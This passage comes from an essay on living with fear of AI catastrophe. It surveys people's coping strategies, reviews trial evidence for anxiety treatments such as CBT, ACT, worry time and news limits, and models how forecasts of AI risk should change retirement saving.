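
Duleba thought that, for most people, the danger from AI belongs mainly among the things they can't control. But she told them to keep striving at something, even something unrelated to AI, and said that this "absolutely still counts". Someone who doesn't know how to make AI safer could, for example, coach a children's football team. This partly answers Sotala, because the children benefit now, whether or not anyone remembers the coaching in a hundred years.

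Other people more often choose not to dwell on their feelings. One mother who thinks humanity may not survive the next two decades still studies how the future might go, but she fears that fully imagining her son's death would break her. She thinks her duty is to help the world rather than to feel its sadness. Ruby would probably disagree with her, but neither account shows that one approach would suit them both.

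Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, divides her life between a "Fast World", in which AI transforms or ends everything within a few years, and a "Slow World", in which there is always next year. She thinks people should work on AI risk in the Fast World but live in the Slow World, and she calls this a form of denial. If a friend gets engaged, she wants to imagine decades of happy marriage so that she can fully share the friend's joy. She also worries that people who live in the Fast World start to pity everyone else, or rush into spending and drinking that they later regret.

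Sarah's habit is less like denial than she suggests, since she returns to the subject when she needs to work on it. It resembles the double awareness of patients who plan a holiday after signing a will, except that she says she wants to delude herself "as thoroughly as I can". She may not need to delude herself. A wedding guest can imagine the couple growing old together without calculating whether they will, and hardly anyone would call that a false belief.

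### What counts as success

Duncan Sabien, a writer and former teacher, thinks he may well die before his child's twelfth birthday. He used to tell unhappy middle-school pupils not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. For example, a girl who can't feel settled until her parents admit they were unfair has given them the power to keep her unhappy. In *A Way to Be Okay*, Sabien applies this advice to AI. He defines success as having done the best he could with what he had, because he can achieve that even if humanity doesn't survive.

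Sabien also warned people against blaming themselves for not taking options they never had. An exhausted engineer may think she failed because she didn't work another ten hours a week, even though she couldn't have. He acknowledged that many people instead underestimate how much choice they have. This is the main risk of his standard, because someone can tell himself he did his best without ever finding out what else he could have done.

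Sabien's spouse, Logan Strohl, thought the essay sounded self-deceptive. Strohl compared it to a story in Kierkegaard about a man who loves a princess he can never marry, then decides that such love is foolish and that a rich brewer's widow would do just as well. Strohl preferred another of Kierkegaard's figures, the "knight of infinite resignation", who keeps loving the princess while accepting that he will never have her. Sabien replied that he had never meant to stop valuing things because they were hard to get, but conceded that he was "actually just wrong" on this point. He came to think that people should be ready to be like the knight.

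With that correction, a person can judge herself by her efforts and still want humanity to survive more than she wants to feel good about herself. If she does her best and achieves nothing, she has still succeeded by this measure. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" counts only improvements in humanity's odds of survival, so she would earn no dignity by that standard.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose a harsher standard in his essay series *Replacing Guilt*. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quoted, he wrote that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". But he didn't think this was a reason for guilt. He thought that once people have learned from a mistake, they should just take whichever available action is most likely to lead to a good future. He also treated despair as a reminder that there is something worth saving.

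Sabien thought his own way of coping was close to Soares's, and the two approaches may feel much the same from day to day. But when a project fails, Sabien can still say that he succeeded at the part that was up to him, which protects him from collapse. Soares has to admit that it failed, which makes it harder for him to carry on with work that feels worthy but does no good.

### Company

Many people who fear catastrophe are lonely. In *Turning 20 in the Probable Pre-Apocalypse*, Mahajan (2025) described his life at university just before his twentieth birthday. For months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because he didn't want the world to end. He stopped going to lectures and spent most of his time in a research building. He felt his effect on the risk would round to zero, but also that he had to try now or lose the chance. Spending hours with friends and hugging people for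 longer seemed to help, although he was still lonely and wasted a lot of time. People told him he looked happier than he had in months, and he wasn't sure what to make of it.

His readers responded with similar stories. A 15-year-old doubted that high school would be normal, let alone university. An 18-year-old in China, whose classmates weren't paying attention to AI, had just held a Secular Solstice for three people and was struck that others felt the same way. A final-year student in an American college town still hadn't met anyone who cared about the possibility, and said even the computer science professors were mostly dismissive.

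People could feel less alone without changing their estimate of the risk. But company can also make things worse if people come to see distress as a sign of how seriously someone takes the danger. One of Yudkowsky's readers took his essay as permission not to join in when everyone else is panicking. Duleba suggested that friends could take turns falling apart and being strong.

### "We will win"

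One woman who thinks AI catastrophe is likely and expects advanced AI soon stays calm by thinking in terms of "we will win", according to a friend. She may be concentrating on winning, as a tennis player concentrates on the next point without calculating her chance of winning the match, or she may have come to believe in victory because the belief keeps her going.

Yudkowsky's trick for getting out of bed can't settle whether "we will win" is a plan or a prediction, because getting up is an action and winning isn't. The woman can plan to work hard, look for allies and keep going after a defeat, so "we will try to win" can be a plan. But "we will win", taken literally, is a prediction, because she can't decide whether governments will cooperate or a safety method will work. Ruby similarly lists "my plan will work" among the things people pretend in order to feel better.

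Suppose she runs a safety project and an experiment shows that its main method fails on larger models. If "we will win" is only something she focuses on, she drops the method, looks for another way to win, and gives her real estimate when a donor asks about the odds. It has become self-deception if she explains away the result to protect her confidence, or if her estimate has risen though she has learned nothing encouraging. Her friend's description is too brief to tell which is true of her.

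Mahajan discussed the same danger with a reader who urged him to believe in himself. The reader argued that a few people might prove crucial and would give up if everyone around them lost heart. Mahajan answered that beliefs adopted for morale can give decision-makers a false picture of the risk. He preferred a culture in which people say that their efforts probably won't be enough and make them anyway. When another reader suggested measuring oneself against other people, he replied that he might sprint faster than his neighbour, but a Boeing 747 would still beat them both.

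Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote a reply to Mahajan because he was worried about young people on the forum. In *You will be OK*, he told them to focus on the futures they could influence. After readers objected to the title, he explained that he meant it as both a prediction and a working hypothesis. He predicted that AI would most likely improve most people's lives enormously. He also proposed, as a working hypothesis, that people live day to day as if they would be OK, even though they might not be.

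People can adopt the working hypothesis without sharing his prediction. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and is choosing between two flats. If her choice doesn't affect the risk, and she would lose just as much in a catastrophe in either flat, the risk lowers the expected value of both equally, so she can ignore it when choosing. This reasoning fails if her choice could lower the risk, or if the benefits of one option come much sooner than those of the other. It also doesn't show that she will be OK, and several readers thought that the honest title would have been closer to "act like you will be OK".

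### Lewis and the atomic bomb

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, gave similar advice in a 1948 essay, *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He was tempted to answer that people should live with the bomb as they would have lived when plague visited London almost every year, or when Vikings might land and cut their throats any night. His readers already lived with cancer, syphilis, air raids and railway accidents. Everyone they loved was going to die anyway, and he thought it ridiculous to mope because scientists had added one more way to die. If the bomb came, it should find people "doing sensible and human things", such as working, reading, bathing the children or playing darts in a pub.

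The passage is popular among people who fear AI. Clara Collier read from it at the 2022 Secular Solstice in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Sarah takes it as support for living in the Slow World, though she admits she is projecting her own idea onto it. But Lewis asked people to stop exaggerating how new their situation was, which they could do without deluding themselves about the bomb.

Lewis's advice still works as advice about fear. A woman who spends every evening dreading AI doesn't make anyone safer, and she misses out on bathing her children. The advice is weaker as an argument that nothing important has changed, because plague and Viking raids killed many people but left others to rebuild, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody. Lewis answered later in the essay that nature would eventually end all life anyway. But people who may die next year still have a good reason to prefer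 dying in fifty years, and the same reasoning applies to a species.

Lewis also said little about prevention, which is the biggest difference between his readers and people who work on AI. Several dangers on his list are much smaller today because people refused to treat them as a normal part of life. Doctors can cure syphilis with penicillin, and engineers have made railways far safer. Someone who took his advice to mean that nobody should think about bombs would have had to discourage the people negotiating to limit them.

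Lewis can be read differently, because "working" is on his list of sensible and human things, and for some people work means reducing the danger. Ordinary parents could also help while carrying on with family life. From 1958, families in and around St Louis sent in hundreds of thousands of their children's baby teeth so that scientists could measure radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. The results helped to build support for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Lewis also wrote that survival isn't worth having unless it can be achieved by honourable and merciful means, which is good advice for anyone tempted to do something drastic about AI.

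### People who broke down or left

A sincere account shows that at least one person has stayed calm while expecting catastrophe, but not that their method made them calm or would work for anyone else. Yudkowsky may stay sane because of his three methods, or he may have an unusually steady temperament that makes the methods easy for him. One of his readers, who admitted having no statistics, thought that most people with a high p(doom) carry on with their lives. If that is right, many calm people don't need a method.

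People are also more likely to write about a method that seemed to work. Suppose 200 people try a method that does nothing, and 40 of them feel better within a year anyway. If 20 of those 40 write about their recovery and only 5 of the other 160 write that the method failed, readers will find four successes for every failure. Greenberg's survey presumably missed many of the people who had quit, and these essays probably miss even more.

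Some people who replied to Mahajan described breaking down, and most of them had recovered. One spent nearly a year burned out, weeping at night while imagining superintelligent machines taking away everyone they loved. They had encountered Yudkowsky's arguments at 21, and at 24 they were working on AI safety and much calmer. Another had become very depressed and gone through a breakup. They credited meditation and coaching with their recovery, and warned Mahajan not to learn about calm from Yudkowsky, whom they considered excellent at other things. Both may be right about what helped them, but people often recover from a bad year, and neither can know whether they would have recovered anyway.

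Others were still struggling. The final-year student who had met nobody else who cared had spent much of the previous semester depressed. The student had tried to escape into romance and wondered how long the distraction would last. Someone who put the risk at about 90% within 20 years had become too depressed to take another job as stressful as the last one, and didn't think this was a rational response.

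A reader in their forties, who had campaigned about advanced AI in the 2000s, recalled that many activists then burned out. The reader thought they had avoided burnout themselves by deliberately never giving the work their full effort, and asked Mahajan how long he could keep up his pace. Mahajan said he was unusually resistant to burnout but had already decided what he would give up if he did burn out.

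People can also cope by leaving. A doctoral student in London was lonely and frightened because nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later he had quit and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

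## Which psychological methods have been tested?

The doctoral student in London might have felt better within a year even if he had stayed. *Severe COVID anxiety among adults in the United Kingdom* reports that the average anxiety score of 204 people fell from 12.4 to 6.8 in six months, although most of them had no therapy from the researchers. A therapist who had treated them all could easily have concluded that the treatment caused the improvement. Randomised trials guard against this mistake, because chance decides who gets a treatment and who waits or gets something else.

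Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. With an effect size of 0.8, the average treated person does better than about 79% of the untreated. The therapist interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* gave roughly that effect size for therapy in general, compared with no treatment. Such figures probably overstate the benefit a little, because many trials compare therapy with a waiting list, and people who expect help soon may do less to help themselves.

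As of early October 2026, PubMed searches had found no trial of any treatment for distress about AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review from August, also leaves the question of how well such distress responds to treatment to future studies. The best substitutes are trials of treatments for other fears, especially fears of real dangers such as a pandemic, cancer or climate change.

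### Weighing the evidence

In cognitive therapy, a client writes down an anxious thought, rates how strongly she believes it, lists the evidence for and against it, and then rates her belief again. Spencer Greenberg gave the example of someone who thinks a friend has stopped liking her because he hasn't answered a text. She may remember that he is always slow to reply, and feel better. In 2014, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled trials of psychological treatments for generalised anxiety disorder and found an effect size of 0.84 compared with control groups. Most of the treatments were forms of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which combines weighing evidence with several other exercises, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of weighing evidence alone.

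Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the exercise is "really unhelpful" for people who have already thought hard about a catastrophe and still find the danger large. Someone who has read both sides for years and settled on a 15% risk will fill in the two columns and arrive at 15% again. If her therapist keeps pressing for a lower number, she may reasonably conclude that he knows less about AI than she does.

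Cancer survivors who fear a relapse are in a similar position, because the cancer really may come back. In 2019, Nina Tauber and colleagues pooled 23 controlled trials of treatments for this fear. Traditional CBT, which tends to question what people believe, had an effect size of 0.24. Newer forms, which try to change how people respond to their thoughts, had an effect size of 0.42. The two kinds of therapy were mostly tested in different trials, so something else may explain the gap, but the result fits Greenberg's point. Both effects are much smaller than the usual effect of treatment for anxiety.

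Weighing evidence can still correct what people believe about worrying itself. A woman who believes "I must think about this constantly" can test that by listing what her thinking led her to do last month. She might find that only one of about sixty hours led to anything, a letter to her senator. She can also question the belief that "if I enjoy dinner, I don't care". If she thinks "I couldn't bear another bad headline", she can remember that she has already borne hundreds. The mother in New Hampshire, who felt that constant thinking would keep her safe, got this kind of help. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, her therapist reminded her that some things were beyond her control and that worrying about them would do no good.

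A therapist can reduce worry without first settling whether the feared thing is true. The clearest evidence comes from patients with a very different problem, persistent delusions that other people meant to harm them. In *A randomised controlled trial of a worry intervention*, therapists worked on the patients' worrying, and it fell about 10 points more than under usual care on a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80. The trial was small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 points.

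### Acceptance and commitment therapy

In acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), the client learns to notice a frightening thought as a thought, for instance by telling herself "I'm having the thought that my children won't grow up", rather than trying to make it less believable. She lets the fear stay without arguing with it or reaching for her phone. Then she asks what kind of mother or colleague she wants to be and does something small that fits, such as reading her children a story. She judges the evening by whether she read the story, even if she is still afraid.

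A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues covered 39 trials of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) with 1,821 patients. ACT had an effect size of 0.57 against control conditions overall and 0.82 against waiting lists alone, but it did not differ clearly from established treatments such as CBT. This fits Boettcher's view that the type of therapy predicts results poorly and that clients do better when they find their therapist empathetic and feel they are on the same team.

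Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) suits fear of AI well, because none of its steps requires the danger to be small. It can go wrong for someone whose only strong value is preventing extinction, because when asked what matters to her, she will go straight back to work. Her therapist would have to help her recall what else she cares about.

### Leaving questions open

Other treatments work directly on intolerance of uncertainty. The client lists what she does to feel certain, such as asking her husband whether AI will be safe. She picks an easy one to skip, predicts what will happen, and afterwards writes down what did happen. Then she tries a harder one. With practice, she may find that bad surprises are rarer than she predicted, or that she copes with them.

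In 2000 Robert Ladouceur and colleagues gave 26 people with generalised anxiety disorder a treatment built around this idea, along with problem-solving and imagining feared events. Afterwards, 77% no longer had the disorder. In 2022 Michel Dugas and colleagues tested only the experiments with uncertainty, in a trial of 60 adults with the same disorder. People who did the experiments improved more than people on a waiting list.

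Guidance from a therapist may help people tolerate uncertainty. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025) tested a five-week online course on 82 Swedish adults. Scores for intolerance of uncertainty fell from about 42 to 36 points among people who also had written feedback from a therapist. They fell by about two points among those who worked alone, too little to distinguish from chance, and stayed at 40 among those on the waiting list.

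No experiment can show someone who fears AI that everything will turn out well, so the predictions she tests have to be about her own reactions. For example, she can learn within a day that she can sleep without knowing the latest forecast.

### Worry time and written worst cases

In scheduled worry time, a person sets aside the same half-hour each day, in the same place and well before bed. When a worry comes up earlier, she writes it down in a few words and puts it off until then. During the half-hour she goes through the list, plans a next step for anything she can solve, and worries about the rest for the time that remains. By then, some items will no longer seem urgent.

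Thomas Borkovec and colleagues showed in 1983 that students who used the method cut their daily worrying more than untreated students. In 2013, Sarah McGowan and Evelyn Behar reported a two-week test on 53 people who worried a great deal, which found larger falls in worry, anxiety and insomnia than in a comparison group. Both studies were small and short. The method should work as well for real dangers as for imaginary ones, because it changes only the times at which people think about them. It also gives people direct evidence against the belief that they must think about the danger constantly.

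Exposure means facing a feared thing without escaping, for long enough to learn that one can bear it. Because nobody can practise an AI catastrophe, a person can write about one instead. She spends 20 or 30 minutes describing her worst case in the first person and present tense, including what she sees and feels, and returns to the same scene on the following days. She doesn't add a comforting ending or look up the odds afterwards.

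In a 2014 trial by Katie Fracalanza, Naomi Koerner and Martin Antony, 57 people with generalised anxiety disorder wrote on three consecutive days about the same worst case, different worst cases or a neutral topic. Worry fell over the next week only among those who wrote about the same worst case each time. Worriers often jump from one disaster to the next, which may stop them from getting used to any of them.

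Exposure has also helped people whose fear has a real basis. Bonnert, Nash and colleagues (2024) described an exposure-based online treatment for people with asthma in *Internet-delivered cognitive–behaviour therapy for anxiety related to asthma*. *Online cognitive behaviour therapy for asthma-related anxiety* (2026) then reported a trial with 90 adults. After 16 weeks, catastrophic thinking about asthma had fallen by 18.5 points more with online therapy than with usual care plus medical education. The therapy group also avoided fewer activities and had better control of their symptoms, although their lung function had not changed.

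People with asthma can test their fear by climbing the stairs and finding that they are still breathing at the top. Writing about an AI catastrophe only teaches someone that they can tolerate the thought of it, though that may be enough to stop them avoiding it. Because repeating a scene isn't always exposure, someone who is overwhelmed by the scene or already replays it for hours every day should do this with a therapist.

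### Limits on news

Greenberg explained why reading every alarming story about AI fails as exposure by describing a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe when he checks constantly and the sky is clear. Someone who follows every AI story may similarly learn that she can cope only because she keeps following the news.

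Greenberg advised people who work on AI to choose a few trusted news sources and ignore the rest, because someone who trusts her system for catching important news can stop watching for it the rest of the time. He guessed that at least 97% of the times people check the news, they learn of no new danger and are only reminded of an old one. He gets his own news from a service that sends one story a day.

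One of the Swedish course's five modules covered checking. Participants learned why checking feeds worry, looked for their own checking habits, and tried to limit or postpone them. In the other modules they kept a diary of helpful and unhelpful worries, solved the problems they could, practised detaching from those they couldn't, and took up more meaningful activities. On a 21-point anxiety scale, their average fell from 13 to 7, while the average for people on the waiting list fell from 13 to 11. The effect size was 0.96. About two-thirds of the improvement in daily functioning seemed to come from the fall in worry.

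Wahlund and colleagues had adapted the course from one they tested in 2020 with 670 people who worried excessively about COVID-19. That version lasted three weeks, involved no therapist and had an effect size of 0.74 compared with a waiting list. It may be the closest of these trials to the AI case, because the danger was real, frightening and constantly in the news. Nobody can tell how much of either result came from the limits on checking.

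Researchers have tested such limits on their own only for other habits, with modest results. Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check email three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Participants felt less stressed in the restricted week. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The users' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news.

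### An invented session

The following case is invented. Priya, a 29-year-old accountant, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 20%. She checks AI news forty times a day for about three minutes each time, which adds up to about two hours. Her therapist says at the start that he won't try to change her estimate.

He asks her to describe one check in detail. At 9:40 that morning, in a meeting, she thought something might have happened, and her anxiety was 60 out of 100. She opened her phone under the table and found nothing serious, and her anxiety dropped to 40. Then she noticed a post hinting at a new model, and within ten minutes her anxiety was at 65 and she was checking again.

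They go through the past week, in which Priya checked about 280 times. One check led her to do something, when she learned of a public consultation on an AI bill that was open for another three weeks. She still rates the thought "if I check less, I'll miss something I have to act on" at 80%. She also predicts that her anxiety will climb all afternoon until she can't work.

They agree on a test. For a week, Priya will read three chosen sources for 15 minutes at 12:30 and again at 6, whether she feels calm or frightened. When she wants to check at other times, she will write down the time and her question, and leave the question for the next slot. She suggests asking a friend to text her if anything big happens. The therapist advises against it, because she would still be relying on someone to keep watch.

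At the next session, Priya reports that she checked 14 times on the day a company released a model and two to five times on each of the other days. Her anxiety usually peaked within ten minutes and had halved after half an hour. She heard about two events several hours late, and neither required anything from her. Her belief that she will miss something important is down to 35%, but her estimate of the probability of catastrophe is still 20%. She spent one of her free evenings answering the consultation and another swimming with her sister.

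### Treating distress about climate change

Psychologists have only begun to test treatments for climate distress. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* reviewed 16 academic studies, of which only seven reported how well an intervention worked. Several dealt with the aftermath of disasters, such as therapy for depressed flood victims in Nigeria, rather than fear of the future.

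The most relevant trial tested ClimateCope, an eight-week online CBT programme in Sweden. Participants chose modules with a therapist, who sent weekly feedback by text message. The material explicitly avoided questioning whether the climate crisis is real or how bad it is. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for 60 people. Effect sizes compared with a waiting list were 0.87 for depression, 0.79 for climate distress and 0.76 for stress. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they did for the climate.

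That last result matters to anyone who fears that calm will make them useless. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but there was no sign that people who felt better stopped caring. Lindhe and colleagues also interviewed nine of the original 60 participants a year later. One still thought about the climate most days but had lost her "doomsday panic" and now felt "a sober concern". Another realised that feeling worse did nothing for the climate. These accounts are probably more positive than average, because so few participants took part and the interviewer had helped to write the programme and had been one of its therapists.

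### Action as a remedy

People often say that taking action cures dread. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem they feared. A couple complained that the survey had no way to report that the work had improved their mental health.

Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students in 2022 and found that those with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression. The link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning, but not among those who took individual action, such as recycling.

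Studies like this can't show that activism protects anyone. Depression may keep people from attending meetings, and activists who burned out may have left before the survey. Campaigners also make friends, and any benefit may come from those friendships. Even if activism does help on average, a survey can't show whether a particular person should hand out leaflets or change careers. To test whether activism helps, researchers could recruit frightened people who want to volunteer and randomly assign them to start now or in three months.

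Trials support activity as a treatment for depression. In behavioural activation, a depressed person lists things she used to enjoy or find meaningful, predicts how much she will enjoy one of them, does it and rates it afterwards. People usually enjoy it more than they expected. A 2016 trial by David Richards and colleagues compared this treatment with CBT in 440 depressed adults. A year later, both groups had the same average score, 8.4 on a 27-point depression scale. The activity doesn't have to address AI risk, so coaching football might help as much as lobbying.

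Action can also make things worse. In a survey response that appears below the 80,000 Hours interview, one person described leaving a happy career working with children because effective altruists had persuaded them they were needed elsewhere. They were unproductive and miserable for years and could not return to their old level of work. A frightened person can reduce this risk by trying the new work one evening a week before giving up a job.

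### Other people

Company can help even if nobody discusses the threat. In a 2021 trial with 240 participants by Maninder Kahlon and colleagues, volunteers with brief training in empathetic conversation regularly telephoned isolated, mostly older adults during the pandemic and talked about whatever they liked. After four weeks, people who got calls were less lonely and less anxious than those who didn't, with effect sizes of about 0.5 for loneliness and 0.35 for anxiety.

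Greenberg thought people could get similar support from friends who don't share their views on AI, as long as they don't turn the conversation into a debate. A researcher could tell her brother, "I have to think about this all day and it disturbs me", and he could sympathise even if he thinks the danger is science fiction. Rodriguez doubted this would work with everyone she knew.

### What therapists advised in autumn 2026

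Therapists who spoke to reporters in September and October 2026 mostly recommended familiar methods. Justin and Jenny Matthews told CBS News that people should limit AI content, avoid looking things up out of fear and focus on what they can control. In The Washington Post, Vaile Wright suggested learning about AI and trying it, while other clinicians recommended exercise, time outdoors and human contact. The Week reported advice to take personal or public action, and to distinguish goals, which machines may take over, from values. Thriveworks, which sells therapy, suggested writing down every feeling about AI.

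| Advice | Support from trials, none of them on AI |
|---|---|
| Limit news and fearful searching | Partial: the Swedish courses combined this with other methods |
| Focus on what you can control | Partial: the same courses taught problem-solving |
| Learn about AI and try it | None for fear of catastrophe |
| Exercise | Good for anxiety and depression in general |
| Spend time with people | Some, mainly for loneliness |
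| Act in your own or public life | Good for activity against depression, none for activism |
| Distinguish goals from values | Partial: ACT includes work on values |
| Write down your feelings | A very small average benefit |

The last row is based on Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 experiments in which people wrote or talked about their feelings. The average effect size was only about 0.15.

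Learning about AI probably helps most with fears about work. In *Nurses' AI training acceptance and tool usage*, nurses who had taken AI training were less anxious about learning to use AI, losing their jobs and humanlike machines. They were no less anxious on the questionnaire section about people's dependence on AI and the risk that it will push humans aside. Calmer nurses may also have been more likely to sign up for training. People who fear AI because they already understand it well have little to gain from more training.

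### How much fear to keep

Greenberg borrowed a question from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped to popularise cognitive therapy: if you had a magic dial that controlled how much fear you felt, where would you set it? Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought their therapists wanted to take all their fear away.

Few people who believe a danger is serious would turn their fear down to zero. Fear draws attention to threats and can prompt people to act, and a parent may feel that having none would mean she had stopped caring. Few would leave it at its maximum either, since terror makes it hard to think, sleep or work. Rodriguez, who had suspected that constant fear was proportionate to the danger, said she would turn hers way down, though not to zero.

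Asking how much fear a person would choose to keep is useful because it leads them to ask what that fear is for. Suppose a man's fear is at 80 and he would choose 20, because he says he would stop going to campaign meetings at zero. He can then ask whether 20 is enough to get him there, and whether a calendar reminder would get him there with less. He may discover that the other 60 points have never led him to do anything. Burns developed the question from his work with patients. It doesn't let anyone set their fear directly, but it can make a person willing to try the methods that trials do support.

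Like Duleba, Greenberg noted that strong emotions come in waves, so someone who chooses 20 doesn't have to feel 20 all day. She might feel 50 while reading a safety report and almost nothing at a birthday party.

### When to get professional help

A person should consider seeing a doctor or therapist if fear of AI has disturbed her sleep, work or relationships for several weeks, or if she has tried and failed to stop checking or asking for reassurance. Jo tells clinicians to look for these problems and to notice whether a patient withdraws from others, relies on a chatbot in place of human support, or holds fixed and unrealistic beliefs, such as that an AI is controlling her personally. A high p(doom) alone is not an illness. New chest pain or trouble breathing needs a medical check before anyone attributes it to anxiety.

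Patients can reasonably ask at the first appointment whether the therapist can treat their worry before the two of them agree on how dangerous AI is. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder should ask for exposure and response prevention, in which people face a trigger without doing the checking or other ritual that usually follows. Medication also helps many people with anxiety disorders or depression.

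Anyone having thoughts of suicide needs help the same day, whatever they believe about the future. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a crisis counsellor.

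## How should the forecasts change savings, children and work?

Someone who feels calmer about AI still has to decide whether to pay into a pension, have a baby or finish a degree. Those decisions depend on what the next few decades will be like, and anyone who takes AI seriously has to plan for three very different futures. An AI catastrophe may kill or disempower everyone. AI may bring abundance, with so much wealth and such capable machines that money and jobs matter far less than now. Or life may stay fairly ordinary, with better software and some upheaval, but with people still paying rent, working for a boss and growing old.

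Many private choices matter most if life stays ordinary. A pension won't help someone who dies in a catastrophe, and people who live in abundance may not need one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, abundance at 30% and ordinary life at 40% can therefore choose a pension mainly with ordinary life in mind. Barak's advice in *You will be OK* rests on similar reasoning. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 415* also considers each future separately, in reply to well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that AI would trap them in a "permanent underclass". He pointed out that without extraordinary AI, human labour won't become obsolete, so AI won't trap them that way.

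### Keeping an ordinary life going

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks catastrophe is very likely but advises people to keep plans that would work in an ordinary future. One reason he gives in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) is that the benefits of spending early shrink quickly. He thinks people could enjoy living as if there were no tomorrow for a day, a week or perhaps a month before it felt empty. He would bring forward a few of the things people most want to do before they die and leave most of life unchanged.

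Debt is a bigger gamble. Suppose a man borrows $40,000, due in 2033, because he expects the world to end before then. If he plans to repay the loan if the world survives, he has to start saving now, so he has gained little. If he doesn't, he will be in serious trouble in 2033 unless he is right about the date. Mowshowitz noted that even Yudkowsky, who thought superhuman AI almost inevitable by 2050, couldn't say when in that period it would come. Mowshowitz made an exception for mortgages, which offer long loans at low rates.

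People who burn bridges because they expect doom can lose jobs and friends, and they may also find it harder to change their minds. Mowshowitz knew people who had once lived as though the end was near, and one of them, Cate Hall, later admitted publicly that she had been very wrong. He thought such admissions become harder when a mistake has dire consequences. Someone who has insulted their employer and spent their savings, for example, has a strong motive to keep believing in doom.

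He also thought that being unprepared for an ordinary future is stressful in itself, and that it matters to the people who love you. These are his judgements, not research findings, and they suit some people better than others. For example, a 75-year-old with a good pension can spend freely with little risk, whatever she thinks about AI.

Mowshowitz doesn't seem to have revised the advice, at least on savings. In late 2026 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe in his lifetime at about 70%, with much of the risk in the next two to 20 years. According to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, he was still planning for retirement, partly for his family's security and peace of mind.

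### How much to save

A simple model shows how much a forecast should change a person's saving. Suppose a woman divides her lifetime earnings between her working years, when she spends c1, and her later years, when she spends c2. She values each amount by its natural logarithm, so an extra $1,000 helps her more when she has little. Let n be the chance that her savings will still matter when she is old. If savings earn no interest, she should choose c1 and c2 to maximize ln(c1) + n ln(c2).

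If she saves a share s of her earnings, she spends 1 − s now and s later. At the best s, saving one more dollar adds as much to her later life as it takes from her present one, so n/s = 1/(1 − s), which gives s = n/(1 + n).

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler rule: multiply normal saving by the chance that transformative AI doesn't come first. This cuts saving more, because it doesn't account for how each saved dollar becomes more valuable to her in old age if she has saved less. The last column of the table shows the model's results if she will also receive a state pension worth 20% of her lifetime earnings.

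| Chance that savings matter (n) | Best share to save | Share under the simpler rule | Best share with a state pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 10% | 0% |

The reductions are more useful than the figures themselves, which start at half only because the model treats working life and later life as equally long. Real workers save much less. Someone who thinks her savings have an even chance of mattering should cut her saving by a third if she has no state pension and by half if she has one. If she has a pension and puts the chance at only 20% (n = 0.2), she can reasonably save nothing.

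Catastrophe and abundance both lower n. A woman who gives each a 20% chance has an n of 0.6. In the basic model she should save 37.5%, whichever outcome she thinks about more.

Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how they manage their own money, and Mint summarised their answers.

| Person | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Still saves |
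| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about a decade ago |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Disaster on the scale of COVID-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Unchanged |

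Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, still saves. He said that in the remaining 0.1% he would rather not be poor, and the Greek newspaper Imera reported that he pays in as much as the rules allow. Under the model, a 0.1% chance would justify saving only about 0.1% of his earnings, but his estimate covers a century and he may need the money within 20 years. A decision about saving depends on how likely a catastrophe is before the money would be spent, which can't be read from a p(doom) for the whole century.

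Soares told The Atlantic's chief executive that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade because he wasn't sure humanity had a long-term future. He also said he did everything he could to prevent extinction and didn't think it inevitable, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Given his estimates of the risk, saving very little is defensible. But that decade has now passed, and someone without a good salary who copied him would be ten years behind on retirement savings.

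The model leaves out several reasons to save. People also need savings before they retire, for example if they fall ill or lose their jobs. Gleave is saving more because he thinks AI may eliminate jobs, including his own. Saving is also easier to reverse than spending. According to Mowshowitz, emptying a US retirement account early takes about a week and costs a 10% penalty plus tax, whereas money already spent can't be recovered. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he kept his money out of his retirement account so that he could reach it in a disaster.

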